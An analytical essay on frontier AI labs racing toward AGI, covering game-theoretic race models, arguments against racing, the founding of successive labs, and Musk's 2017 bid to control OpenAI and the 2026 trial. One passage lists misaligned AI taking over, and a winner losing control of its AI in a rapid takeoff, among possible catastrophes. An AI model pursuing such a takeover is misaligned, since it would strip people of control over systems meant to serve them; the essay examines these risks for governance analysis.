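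*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, much more bleakly, that if the winner's advantage is large enough, players will race however terrible the shared catastrophe. The disagreement seems to depend on how much the winner gains and whether a firm can respond when its rival slows down. Even in the more hopeful model, as in Grace's game, firms hold back only if they recognise the danger.

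*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much racing raises the risk of catastrophe. In its model, three labs pass through a takeoff period, from AI that automates the engineering of AI to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gets the full commercial benefit of arriving sooner but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. The labs take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule limiting research at all three would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%.

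These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted how much the labs value the prize until they raced at that speed. The comparisons are more useful than the totals. Extra labs make each lab race harder if the total danger at a given level of research stays the same. If each lab instead adds its own fixed danger, each may do less research as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less, so a single careful lab achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab.

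### The case against racing to AGI

Even a founder who accepts that races are dangerous may think that losing one is worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute this, mainly for states but in terms that also apply to labs. They describe an actor as racing when its main aim in developing AI is to get AGI before others do. The case for racing, as they present it, has these premises:

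1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Controlling it while rivals don't would give a decisive strategic advantage.
3. One's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Someone else is racing or probably will.

Supporters add that reaching AGI sooner would bring its benefits sooner, that safety researchers need advanced models to work on, and that AI may soon speed up its own development. They see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does.

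Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant all four premises and argue that racing would still be too dangerous. They list five kinds of catastrophe. Misaligned AI could take over, a small group could misuse AI that obeyed it, a state could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a series of disruptions could add up to a collapse, or people could gradually hand their power to machines. Solving alignment, the technical problem of getting AI to do what its makers intend, would remove only the first. Preventing the others requires laws, agreements and institutions, which take time to build and depend on an openness that racing discourages.

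Racing also undermines technical safety research. Much of that research tries to detect when a model is becoming dangerous, which helps only if developers can then stop. If racing makes AI advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. This is a good answer to the claim that safety work needs frontier models, because even if researchers need those models, they also need time to study them.

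They also question whether winning the race would give the winner control. The winner might need to be many levels ahead, not just one, and states could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. Like Scott Alexander, they think a very rapid takeoff would make the winner more likely to lose control of its own AI.

They also reject the premise that rivals will race anyway. Like Grace, they think this belief can be self-fulfilling, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. In 2025 they did not think an AGI race had started, since talent still moved freely between labs and countries, anyone could download many advanced models, and governments were investing relatively little. They recommend cooperation, with ways to verify and enforce agreements. They are less sure about deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that goes too far, because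 it might lead to war.

They sum up each stage in a table of payoffs for one side. Only the order of the numbers is supposed to matter.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | We race alone | Both race | We hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

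The argument depends mostly on the last row. Before that row, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a cautious player would still race. With the final numbers, holding back is better if the chance that the rival races is below two in three. The case against racing therefore holds only if cooperation is both valuable and fairly likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge this when they call international cooperation essential, and they take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race.

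This leaves a private lab with a harder problem than a state has, because a lab can't sign treaties or impose sanctions and usually has several rivals. If it has four, and each independently has a 20% chance of racing whatever happens, there is a 59% chance that at least one will race. But a founder who has not yet started a lab doesn't have to win a race to survive. The payoff of zero for holding back alone describes a state that fears domination by a rival. It is much less clear that abstaining would leave a founder, or anyone else, so badly off.

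### Can a careful leader slow the race down?

The models have one encouraging result for founders, which is that a lead can leave room for safety. In the 2013 model with public information, the bigger a leader's lead, the more precautions it can take and still win. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader stops and waits. A careful lab that is ahead might therefore use its lead to take precautions or pause, when a careless lab would not.

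There is some experimental support for this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a simple race game played in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than those ahead. The opponent's behaviour was the most reliable influence, with the odds of a player choosing unsafe development about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made an unsafe choice.

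The evidence is modest. The experimenters had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that people's general attitude to risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction. They found the effects of position and the opponent only by exploring the data afterwards. The effect of position was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a lab that races puts everyone at risk.

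Even if leaders are more careful, every new lab starts behind. It has to race before it can lead, and its progress shrinks the leader's margin. In the 2013 model, the average gap between the top two teams falls from a third of *µ* with two teams to a quarter with three and a sixth with five. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, also suggests that the danger can come when a laggard catches up, because one that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it draws level with the leader. So a founder who wants someone to have a comfortable margin has a reason not to enter, unless the present leader would waste that margin.

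A lead also helps only if the leader gives it up, and recent leads have been too short to allow a long pause. The leader would get more from stopping if its rivals then stopped too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei agreed but thought such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and study what would make such restraint possible. In their model, if each firm sees immediately when the other stops and knows the other is rational, neither pushes the technology past a definite limit. If news of a stop travels too slowly, they may race until disaster, and if trust is low, they always do. Faster news does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

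Founders also reply that a careful lab can make rivals compete on safety. Armstrong and his co-authors leave this out, because safety in their model only slows a team down. But customers may prefer a model that does not leak their data or insult their clients. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that build products on top of another firm's language model. Competition generally makes these companies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But the supplier of the underlying model may spend too little, because it does not collect the full value of its precautions. Frontier labs are suppliers of this kind, so the first finding applies less to them.

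Customers are also unlikely to pay much to reduce a danger that would fall mostly on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure and notes that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious competitors. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, though evidence that these work in the long term is limited. Even if labs competed successfully on safety, this might do less than a slowdown. If every lab in Gan's scenario devoted 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

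### How each lab answered the one before

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few companies admitted to working on AGI. Hassabis wanted to "solve intelligence" and use the result to solve other problems, especially in science. Legg was also motivated by concern about AI's risks, and in 2011 he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Google bought the company in 2014, which gave a small group of researchers access to one of the world's largest stores of computing power.

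OpenAI followed in December 2015. In May of that year, Altman had proposed that someone other than Google should build AI first. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, thought Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take the danger seriously. In its gentler public announcement, OpenAI promised to advance AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, free from the need to make money, and to encourage its researchers to publish.

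Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2021 in search of a safer approach, were confident that larger models would keep improving. Several had helped show this through their work on GPT-3 and on "scaling laws", which predict how a model's performance improves with its size, data and computing power.

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He registered xAI the same month. When he presented the company in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. He wanted xAI to understand the true nature of the universe, and thought a very curious AI would be safe because it would find humanity interesting.

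Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its only product would be safe superintelligence, and it would have no commercial distractions. The founders planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

After DeepMind, each new lab was founded partly out of distrust of an existing one, and founders who warned about the danger kept adding competitors. In the model's terms, the number of teams rose and enmity was high from the start. This does not prove that any particular founder was wrong, since the existing labs may have deserved the distrust.

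### Did safety-minded founders speed up AI?

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety advocate, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, and he was then running OpenAI, which benefited from the acceleration. But he had also co-founded the company, so he was well placed to know why the founders started it.

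The strongest evidence that seeking control speeds up a race comes from OpenAI. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but kept it from the general public. Within weeks of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced a rival chatbot in February 2023. That month Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, said of Google that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". In April Google merged its two main AI groups into Google DeepMind to compete better, whereas Armstrong and his co-authors had recommended mergers as a way to reduce the danger.

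OpenAI also contributed to safety. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI from human judgements of its behaviour, partly as safety research. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT helpful and polite. The method made models easier to control and much easier to sell, so it can't be classed simply as improving safety or speeding up the race.

Anthropic's early conduct was more restrained. It wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Holding the model back probably delayed the chatbot boom by some months, which is evidence that a careful lab can behave differently. But OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, which suggests how little one lab's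 restraint can achieve. Since early 2024, Anthropic has been one of the companies setting the pace. It has also done substantial research on understanding and controlling models, so it has almost certainly contributed to both the speed and the safety of AI development.

The evidence that xAI sped up the race is much clearer than the evidence that it made AI safer. In 2024 it built a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in about four months, which put pressure on competitors to build faster. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without the safety report that other labs usually publish, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it for this. Safe Superintelligence's effect is harder to judge. It has stayed out of the race to release products, but by April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion when it had nothing to sell. Valuations like that make it easier for other researchers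 with a safer plan to raise money for new labs.

### What the record can't settle

It is unclear when the technology would have arrived without OpenAI. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Chips were improving, and other companies might have discovered that larger models worked. Sutskever left Google for OpenAI and might have done similar work had he stayed. Without ChatGPT, a public chatbot might have appeared a few months or several years later.

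What Google would have done with a long lead is equally uncertain. In the 2013 model, a team without rivals takes full precautions. But that result assumes the team understands the danger, and OpenAI's founders doubted that Google did. Without competition, Google might have tested its AI systems patiently, or it might have put them into its products without much thought, with no independent lab to warn of the danger.

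The timing of acceleration also matters. Bringing ChatGPT forward by a year gave researchers and governments an earlier warning, though it also attracted the money that pays for faster progress. Acceleration during a takeoff would have fewer such benefits. At the labs' racing speed in Gan's scenario, one extra month lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%, a difference equal to the entire gain from entry in the original break-even example. If that scenario is anywhere near right, a careful lab whose competition shortens the takeoff by a single month may cancel the gain it hoped to achieve by entering.

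## Should one founder control the company? OpenAI's dispute from 2017 to 2026

In April 2016 a journalist asked Elon Musk to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears about AI hysterical. In a draft reply, reproduced in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk wrote that he and his colleagues had created OpenAI because AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person". Seventeen months later he asked for a majority of the shares in a new OpenAI company, the post of chief executive and initial control of its board. He may have seen no contradiction, since he expected to give up control quite soon. His co-founders nearly agreed but then refused, and the dispute went to a jury in 2026.

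### The general case for founder control, and against it

Founders of technology companies usually keep control through shares with extra votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder who owns 9.1% of the company can outvote all the other shareholders together. Google's founders used such shares when they listed the company in 2004, and Zuckerberg controls Meta the same way.

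A founder who controls the company can act quickly, without having to persuade anyone else. Responsibility is also clearer, because a founder who can overrule everyone can't blame others for a bad decision the way members of a committee can. For an AI lab, the most important benefit is probably protection from investors. If a lab wants to spend six months testing a model while a rival takes its customers, shareholders may try to replace the chief executive, but they can't remove a founder who holds most of the votes.

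A company that gets these benefits from one founder's control is also exposed to that founder's mistakes. Suppose the founder judges important questions correctly 80% of the time, and each of five directors does so 70% of the time. If the directors make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 84% of the time, more often than the founder. The board loses this advantage if the founder picks the directors and they vote as the founder wishes. Having one person clearly responsible is also less useful if nobody can dismiss that person.

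Founders can also change. If each year brings a 5% chance that a founder loses their judgement, their interest in the mission or their good intentions, the chance of this happening within ten years is about 40%. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that the case for giving founders shares with extra votes weakens as a company ages, because the founder's special skills matter less while the founder can often keep control with a shrinking stake. They proposed that such shares expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. An AI lab has another reason to set an expiry date, because a founder's mistakes would do the most harm when the technology was most powerful, and the founder would also have the most to lose by stepping back then.

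### Why OpenAI's founders wanted a company

In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever explained to Musk why OpenAI needed much more computing power. Large clusters had once been useful mainly for running many experiments at once, so a university could still keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to use hundreds of chips in a single experiment, and the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger. In July Sutskever proposed expanding OpenAI's stock of graphics chips from 600 to 5,000. The expansion would cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. Spending on hardware would then have to grow exponentially. He thought the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion in total.

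Donors seemed unlikely to give that much, and a charity has no shares to sell. Musk had suggested an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit as early as November 2015. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes messages in which Greg Brockman described a conversation with Musk on 13 July 2017. Musk had said that a nonprofit was definitely right at the start but might not be right any more, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman sketched a plan for OpenAI to remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a company combining research with hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at an unspecified date. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat leading players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

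OpenAI published these messages to help its defence against Musk's lawsuit, so the selection probably favours OpenAI. But the emails show that both sides wanted a for-profit company before they fell out over who would run it. They also show that Sutskever wanted a great deal of power for the lab, and proposed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", if possible through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. He later objected to one person controlling OpenAI, but not to OpenAI being far ahead of everyone else.

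### What Musk asked for

Shivon Zilis, a go-between, sent Musk a summary of his colleagues' concerns on 28 August. By her account, Brockman and Sutskever could accept him having near full control at first if he worked on OpenAI for five to ten hours a week. They wondered whether everyone else, acting together, could overrule him in extreme cases. Their one firm condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI and that power over the company would be spread more widely after the first two or three years. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to start their own company.

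The talks continued anyway. A message dated 4 September describes Musk as almost immovable on owning 50–60% of the shares. OpenAI says that Zilis wrote it, but it appears under Brockman's name in the archives. OpenAI also says that Musk insisted on being chief executive, and that he told his colleagues on a call that he didn't care about equity for himself but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

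Musk set out his plan for the board in an email to Sutskever on 13 September. Ordinary shareholders would formally elect Sutskever, Brockman and Altman to three seats. The first investors, among whom Musk would hold most of the shares, would have the right to appoint four directors, "not three". The fourth seat would give Musk a majority, whereas three seats each could have led to deadlock. He did not expect to fill his seats at once, but wrote that he would have initial control and that this would "change quickly". New investors and independent members would then enlarge the board to 12 people, or probably 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world.

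| Size of board | Musk's four seats | The other founders' three seats | Everyone else | Musk's position in an ordinary vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 43% | none | Decides alone |
| 8 | 50% | 38% | 1 seat | Can block but not decide |
| 12 | 33% | 25% | 5 seats | Needs three allies |
| 16 | 25% | 19% | 9 seats | Needs five allies |

Musk called 25% influence his minimum comfort level. He counted the four founders as one side, with seven of the board's sixteen votes. He wrote that if everyone else they had invited onto the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose".

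### Two readings of the same plan

On this reading, the plan is fairly generous. Musk would have supplied much of the money and brought experience of running two difficult companies, and he would have lost his majority as soon as the board gained an eighth member. That limit resembles the expiry date that Bebchuk and Kastiel recommend.

But the plan set no date, and the board could grow only with Musk's consent. He proposed that all but one of the existing directors would have to approve adding or removing a member. On a board of seven, six would have to agree, so Musk's four directors could reject every candidate and keep their majority indefinitely. The three other founders could also block a candidate, which protected them against a board full of Musk's friends, but a deadlock would have left Musk in control. Even on a board of sixteen, his four directors could have prevented the removal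 of any one of them.

In practice, OpenAI's need for money might have forced Musk to admit new board members. Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise far more than $100 million at the outset, and big investors tend to ask for a board seat. Selling shares to investors would also have threatened his majority stake. Someone who owns 55% of a company loses the majority once it issues others new shares equal to a tenth of the existing ones. But this pressure would have been weak if Musk could provide the money himself.

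The purpose of the shares was also unclear. On 4 September, Zilis asked Brockman what power a given percentage of the shares would carry if the board held all the power. Someone in the exchange replied that the real question was when, if ever, the company would move to a traditional board. This mattered because shareholders normally elect a traditional board, and a majority shareholder can often choose all of it. Musk's influence might have fallen to 25% on a large board and then risen to full control after such a change.

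Both sides could describe the plan honestly and still disagree about it, because Musk described what he expected to do, while his colleagues came to worry about what the plan would let him do. On 15 September, while the two sides were still negotiating, Musk's wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

### The email of 20 September

Brockman and Sutskever were about to make their final commitment when they decided they had made a mistake. In a 20 September email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts", they told Musk and Altman that they had kept quiet about their concerns for fear of losing both men as partners. They also said they had not seriously considered what success would mean because it "seemed so hubristic". To keep Musk, they were still willing to give up their equity and personal control, and to make themselves easy to fire.

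They argued mainly that Musk's present intentions could not bind him later. He had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but during the negotiation he had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. He said he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. They feared that as the company approached AGI, he would choose to keep his control, whatever he intended now. This could have happened even if Musk was sincere, since he would have been deciding whether to give up control when it was worth most.

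Musk had apparently told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that it would not last, because a company on track to AGI would be "much more important than any individual". A start-up with a few dozen researchers can hardly survive losing its best ones, but a company with finished models, large data centres and plenty of money can replace them, especially if AI does more and more of the research. Events have only partly confirmed this. In the crisis of November 2023, which the next section covers, OpenAI's staff proved very powerful by threatening to leave. But they used that power to bring back a chief executive, so the threat is a poor safeguard against a leader whom most of the staff support.

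They also pointed out that Musk feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an AGI dictatorship. They shared that fear, and saw no sense in creating a company where Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, when another structure could avoid that possibility. They didn't name such a structure in the email, but they did identify one conflict that Musk's plan might have created. Sutskever expected any purchase of Cerebras to go through Musk's company Tesla, which had a duty to its shareholders but none to OpenAI's mission.

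Musk could have answered that refusing him was risky too. Brockman and Sutskever admitted in the same email that OpenAI's chance of success was greatest if they joined forces with him. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that his money and reputation would have raised OpenAI's chance of leading from 20% to 30%, and that an OpenAI under an abusive founder would be no better than its rivals. Accepting his terms would have been worthwhile if the chance of abuse was below one in three. If abuse would do as much harm as a well-run OpenAI would do good, the limit falls to one in six. A person could reasonably have accepted or refused his terms in 2017.

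### Their doubts about Altman

In the email, Brockman and Sutskever were almost as frank about Altman, who also wanted to be chief executive. They praised his answers to hard problems, but said they had not been able to trust his judgement fully because they did not understand his "cost function", meaning what he was really trying to achieve. His stated reasons for wanting the title had changed, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

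They had valued Altman partly as a counterweight to Musk. They wrote that OpenAI had succeeded because both men were in it, and that Altman had stood his ground on long-term control of AGI when they were ready to ignore the question. They thought they were much worse at opposing Musk themselves. If they were right, Musk's departure would solve one problem but leave Altman without a counterweight of similar standing.

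They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and for not pressing the question of control because their shares seemed good enough. Any plan that relies on co-founders to restrain a founder has this weakness, because a large stake in the company gives them a reason not to.

### Musk's reply and his exit

Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough, and that they should either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. Within the hour he added that he was not giving them an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer on offer. The next morning Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

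Brockman and Sutskever agreed to continue as a nonprofit. Altman told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in them, had found their messages inconsistent and at times childish, and needed ten days away to think. Brockman and Sutskever believed OpenAI could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman was sure only of tens of millions, though he mentioned a possible $100 million from "Holden", who disliked the move to a for-profit. This was presumably Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the funder Open Philanthropy.

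According to OpenAI, Musk then proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla, with a budget of $1 billion that would grow exponentially, but the team did not want to work there. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman proposed a large expansion instead. He wanted to try hard to remain a nonprofit, since OpenAI's duty should be to humanity, and wrote that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Musk resigned as co-chair in February. That December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering beside DeepMind and Google at 0% unless its execution and resources changed dramatically.

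He was wrong about that, and OpenAI took the lead with no founder in the position he had demanded. But it did need the resources he spoke of. In March 2019 it created a company that capped investors' returns and answered to the nonprofit. OpenAI says it sent Musk the announcement in advance, and that he asked only that it say explicitly that he had no financial interest in the company. OpenAI soon came to depend on Microsoft's money, so avoiding one man's control did not free it from powerful backers.

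### The trial of 2026

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of "stealing a charity". By then he owned a competitor, xAI. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit while the case went on. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called it a "toss-up" whether anyone had created a charitable trust, and saw evidence that Musk had himself considered converting OpenAI. But she thought the question mattered enough to the public to justify an early trial.

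Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint (Fortune, 2026). These alleged that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

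Musk said in court that it was not acceptable to steal a charity. He testified that he had been open to a small for-profit arm that supported the nonprofit, as long as the tail did not wag the dog. He defended his request for initial control by saying that he was providing most of the money and that his share would shrink as others joined. This defence matches his email of 13 September, but the email describes a company in which Musk would hold majority equity, which is hard to reconcile with a small supporting arm.

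Brockman had to explain his private diary. In the autumn of 2017 he had wondered in it whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose, and what would take his own wealth to $1 billion. In another entry he wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI said that Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary out of context. Brockman testified that his stake in the company was now worth nearly $30 billion. The diary is awkward for OpenAI because it suggests that both concern for humanity and hope of a fortune motivated him, as he and Sutskever had partly admitted at the time. It does not weaken their argument against Musk's control, which could be sound even if they stood to gain from it.

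Altman testified that Musk's demand for control had made him very uncomfortable. He said that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to that control if he died, Musk replied that perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman is the only source for this version of the exchange, and he had a strong motive to make Musk look bad. But the founders were right to ask, because voting shares can be inherited, and an heir may have none of the qualities that led people to trust the founder.

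OpenAI argued that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the company said Musk had known this and sued because he couldn't have unilateral control. Musk's lawyers spent much of their effort questioning Altman's honesty. Each side thus presented the other's leader as someone who should not be in charge of AGI, and the jury did not have to decide whether either was right.

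### A verdict about dates

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021 for the three counts the jury decided. Jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before those dates, and his knowledge of the 2019 restructuring probably counted against him.

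Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that a claim had been filed too late. As Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains, they never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal. He was right that the jury had not cleared OpenAI, but it had not found against OpenAI either, so the verdict does not support his statement that Altman and Brockman plainly enriched themselves by stealing a charity.

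The appeal has moved slowly. A losing party must normally wait to appeal until the court has decided every claim in a case, and Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still open. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, so that he could appeal at once. As of 10 August, when Mondaq's account ends, she had not entered one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said that people can very rarely appeal such findings, because a time limit is usually a clear rule.

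Other disputes between the two companies are easy to confuse with this one. xAI went to the appeals court in July 2026 over a separate lawsuit about trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's companies also have an antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas, which Infobae says will go to trial on 15 March 2027. In the Oakland case, the judge appointed a mediator in July to try to settle everything still undecided. She had already expressed doubts about Musk's antitrust claims there, given the "fierce competition" in AI. None of these proceedings is likely to determine whether one person should control an AI lab.

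### The "ring of power"

Altman gave his own account of the dispute in a blog post in April 2026, a little over two weeks before the trial. Someone had just thrown a firebomb at his house, and a long magazine article had recently questioned whether he could be trusted. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that makes people do crazy things, referring to the ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's novels that corrupts whoever holds it. The ring was the all-consuming idea of being the one who controls AGI, not AGI itself. He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring, and keeping democratic institutions in charge. He was proud of having refused Musk unilateral control, but he regretted how he had handled his conflict with OpenAI's board in 2023.

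This describes well how the argument for seeking the lead can take hold of people. A founder who believes that the wrong person's control of AGI would be a disaster can justify almost anything to prevent it, including taking control personally. Musk feared that Hassabis would control AGI, and then Sutskever and Brockman feared that Musk would. Altman did not claim to be immune, and his diagnosis applies to all the labs.

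Altman's critics answer that he already has something close to the ring. He leads one of the most powerful AI companies in the world, and when its board dismissed him, he returned to the job within days. In an October 2022 message that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that he had no equity in the company and never had. That is some evidence that he was not doing it for the money, but little evidence about power, which can also come from the loyalty of staff and investors. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman had asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and he has held it since 2019.

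They also doubt that sharing the technology means sharing control of it. OpenAI's founders had made this distinction by January 2016, when Sutskever told his colleagues that "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once OpenAI had built it, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup". Hundreds of millions of people now use ChatGPT, but they have no vote on what OpenAI trains next, when it releases a model or who runs the company. To give up the ring in his own sense, Altman would have to let someone else make some of those decisions, even when he was sure the decision was wrong.

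## Do governance structures and safety promises hold under pressure?

Brockman and Sutskever refused Musk in 2017 because his good intentions at the time could not bind him later. No lab's present intentions can bind it later either. Step five of the argument holds only if a company keeps its aims while its budget grows from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions and its founders become some of the richest people alive. Several founders foresaw this problem and tried to bind themselves with trusts, profit caps, charters and pledges. Most of these commitments have now had at least one serious test.

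### How a lab's aims can change

A frontier lab has to spend money long before it earns it. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion a quarter. Only $69.8 billion falls due within a year, and Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale. It could therefore afford to pause for some months, but it could hardly meet all its commitments unless its revenue kept growing.

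Investors can apply pressure without votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A founder who keeps every shareholder vote may still find such a term hard to ignore.

Staff are another source of pressure, because a lab without its best researchers soon falls behind. They can use this power to hold a leader to the mission, or to oppose a leader whose devotion to it threatens the value of their shares. Money also affects how freely they speak. Until the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the practice in *Vox* in May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company.

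Competition can change what a lab does without changing anyone's values. In 2023 Anthropic worried about safety research that would speed up dangerous technology. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reads the company's 2026 prospectus as making "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, the core of the business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The same people could sincerely hold both positions if they believe the safest lab has to win. Herbst (2026), in the newsletter essay *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, thinks the same is true of the whole industry, and that the labs race mainly because each fears the others.

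A lab's aims can also drift if its more cautious staff leave faster than the rest. Suppose half of a lab's staff put caution first and half put speed first. Each year 20% of the cautious group and 5% of the others resign, and the lab hires replacements with the same mix of views as the remaining staff. After five years, only about 30% of the staff would put caution first, even though nobody had changed their mind. The lab would then choose its next leaders mostly from the other 70%. Many of OpenAI's more cautious people have resigned, including the group that founded Anthropic.

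### Does power change the people who hold it?

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, tested whether the effect of power depends on a person's moral identity, which is how much traits such as being fair, caring and generous matter to their sense of self. In a survey of 173 working adults, people who felt powerful reported more self-interested behaviour if their moral identity was weak, and less if it was strong.

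A survey can't show that power caused the difference, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 102 undergraduates. Some wrote about a time when they had power and others about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to 10 points from a shared pool of 500. The points counted as tickets in a $100 lottery, and the pool could run out if people took too many. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about having power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5.

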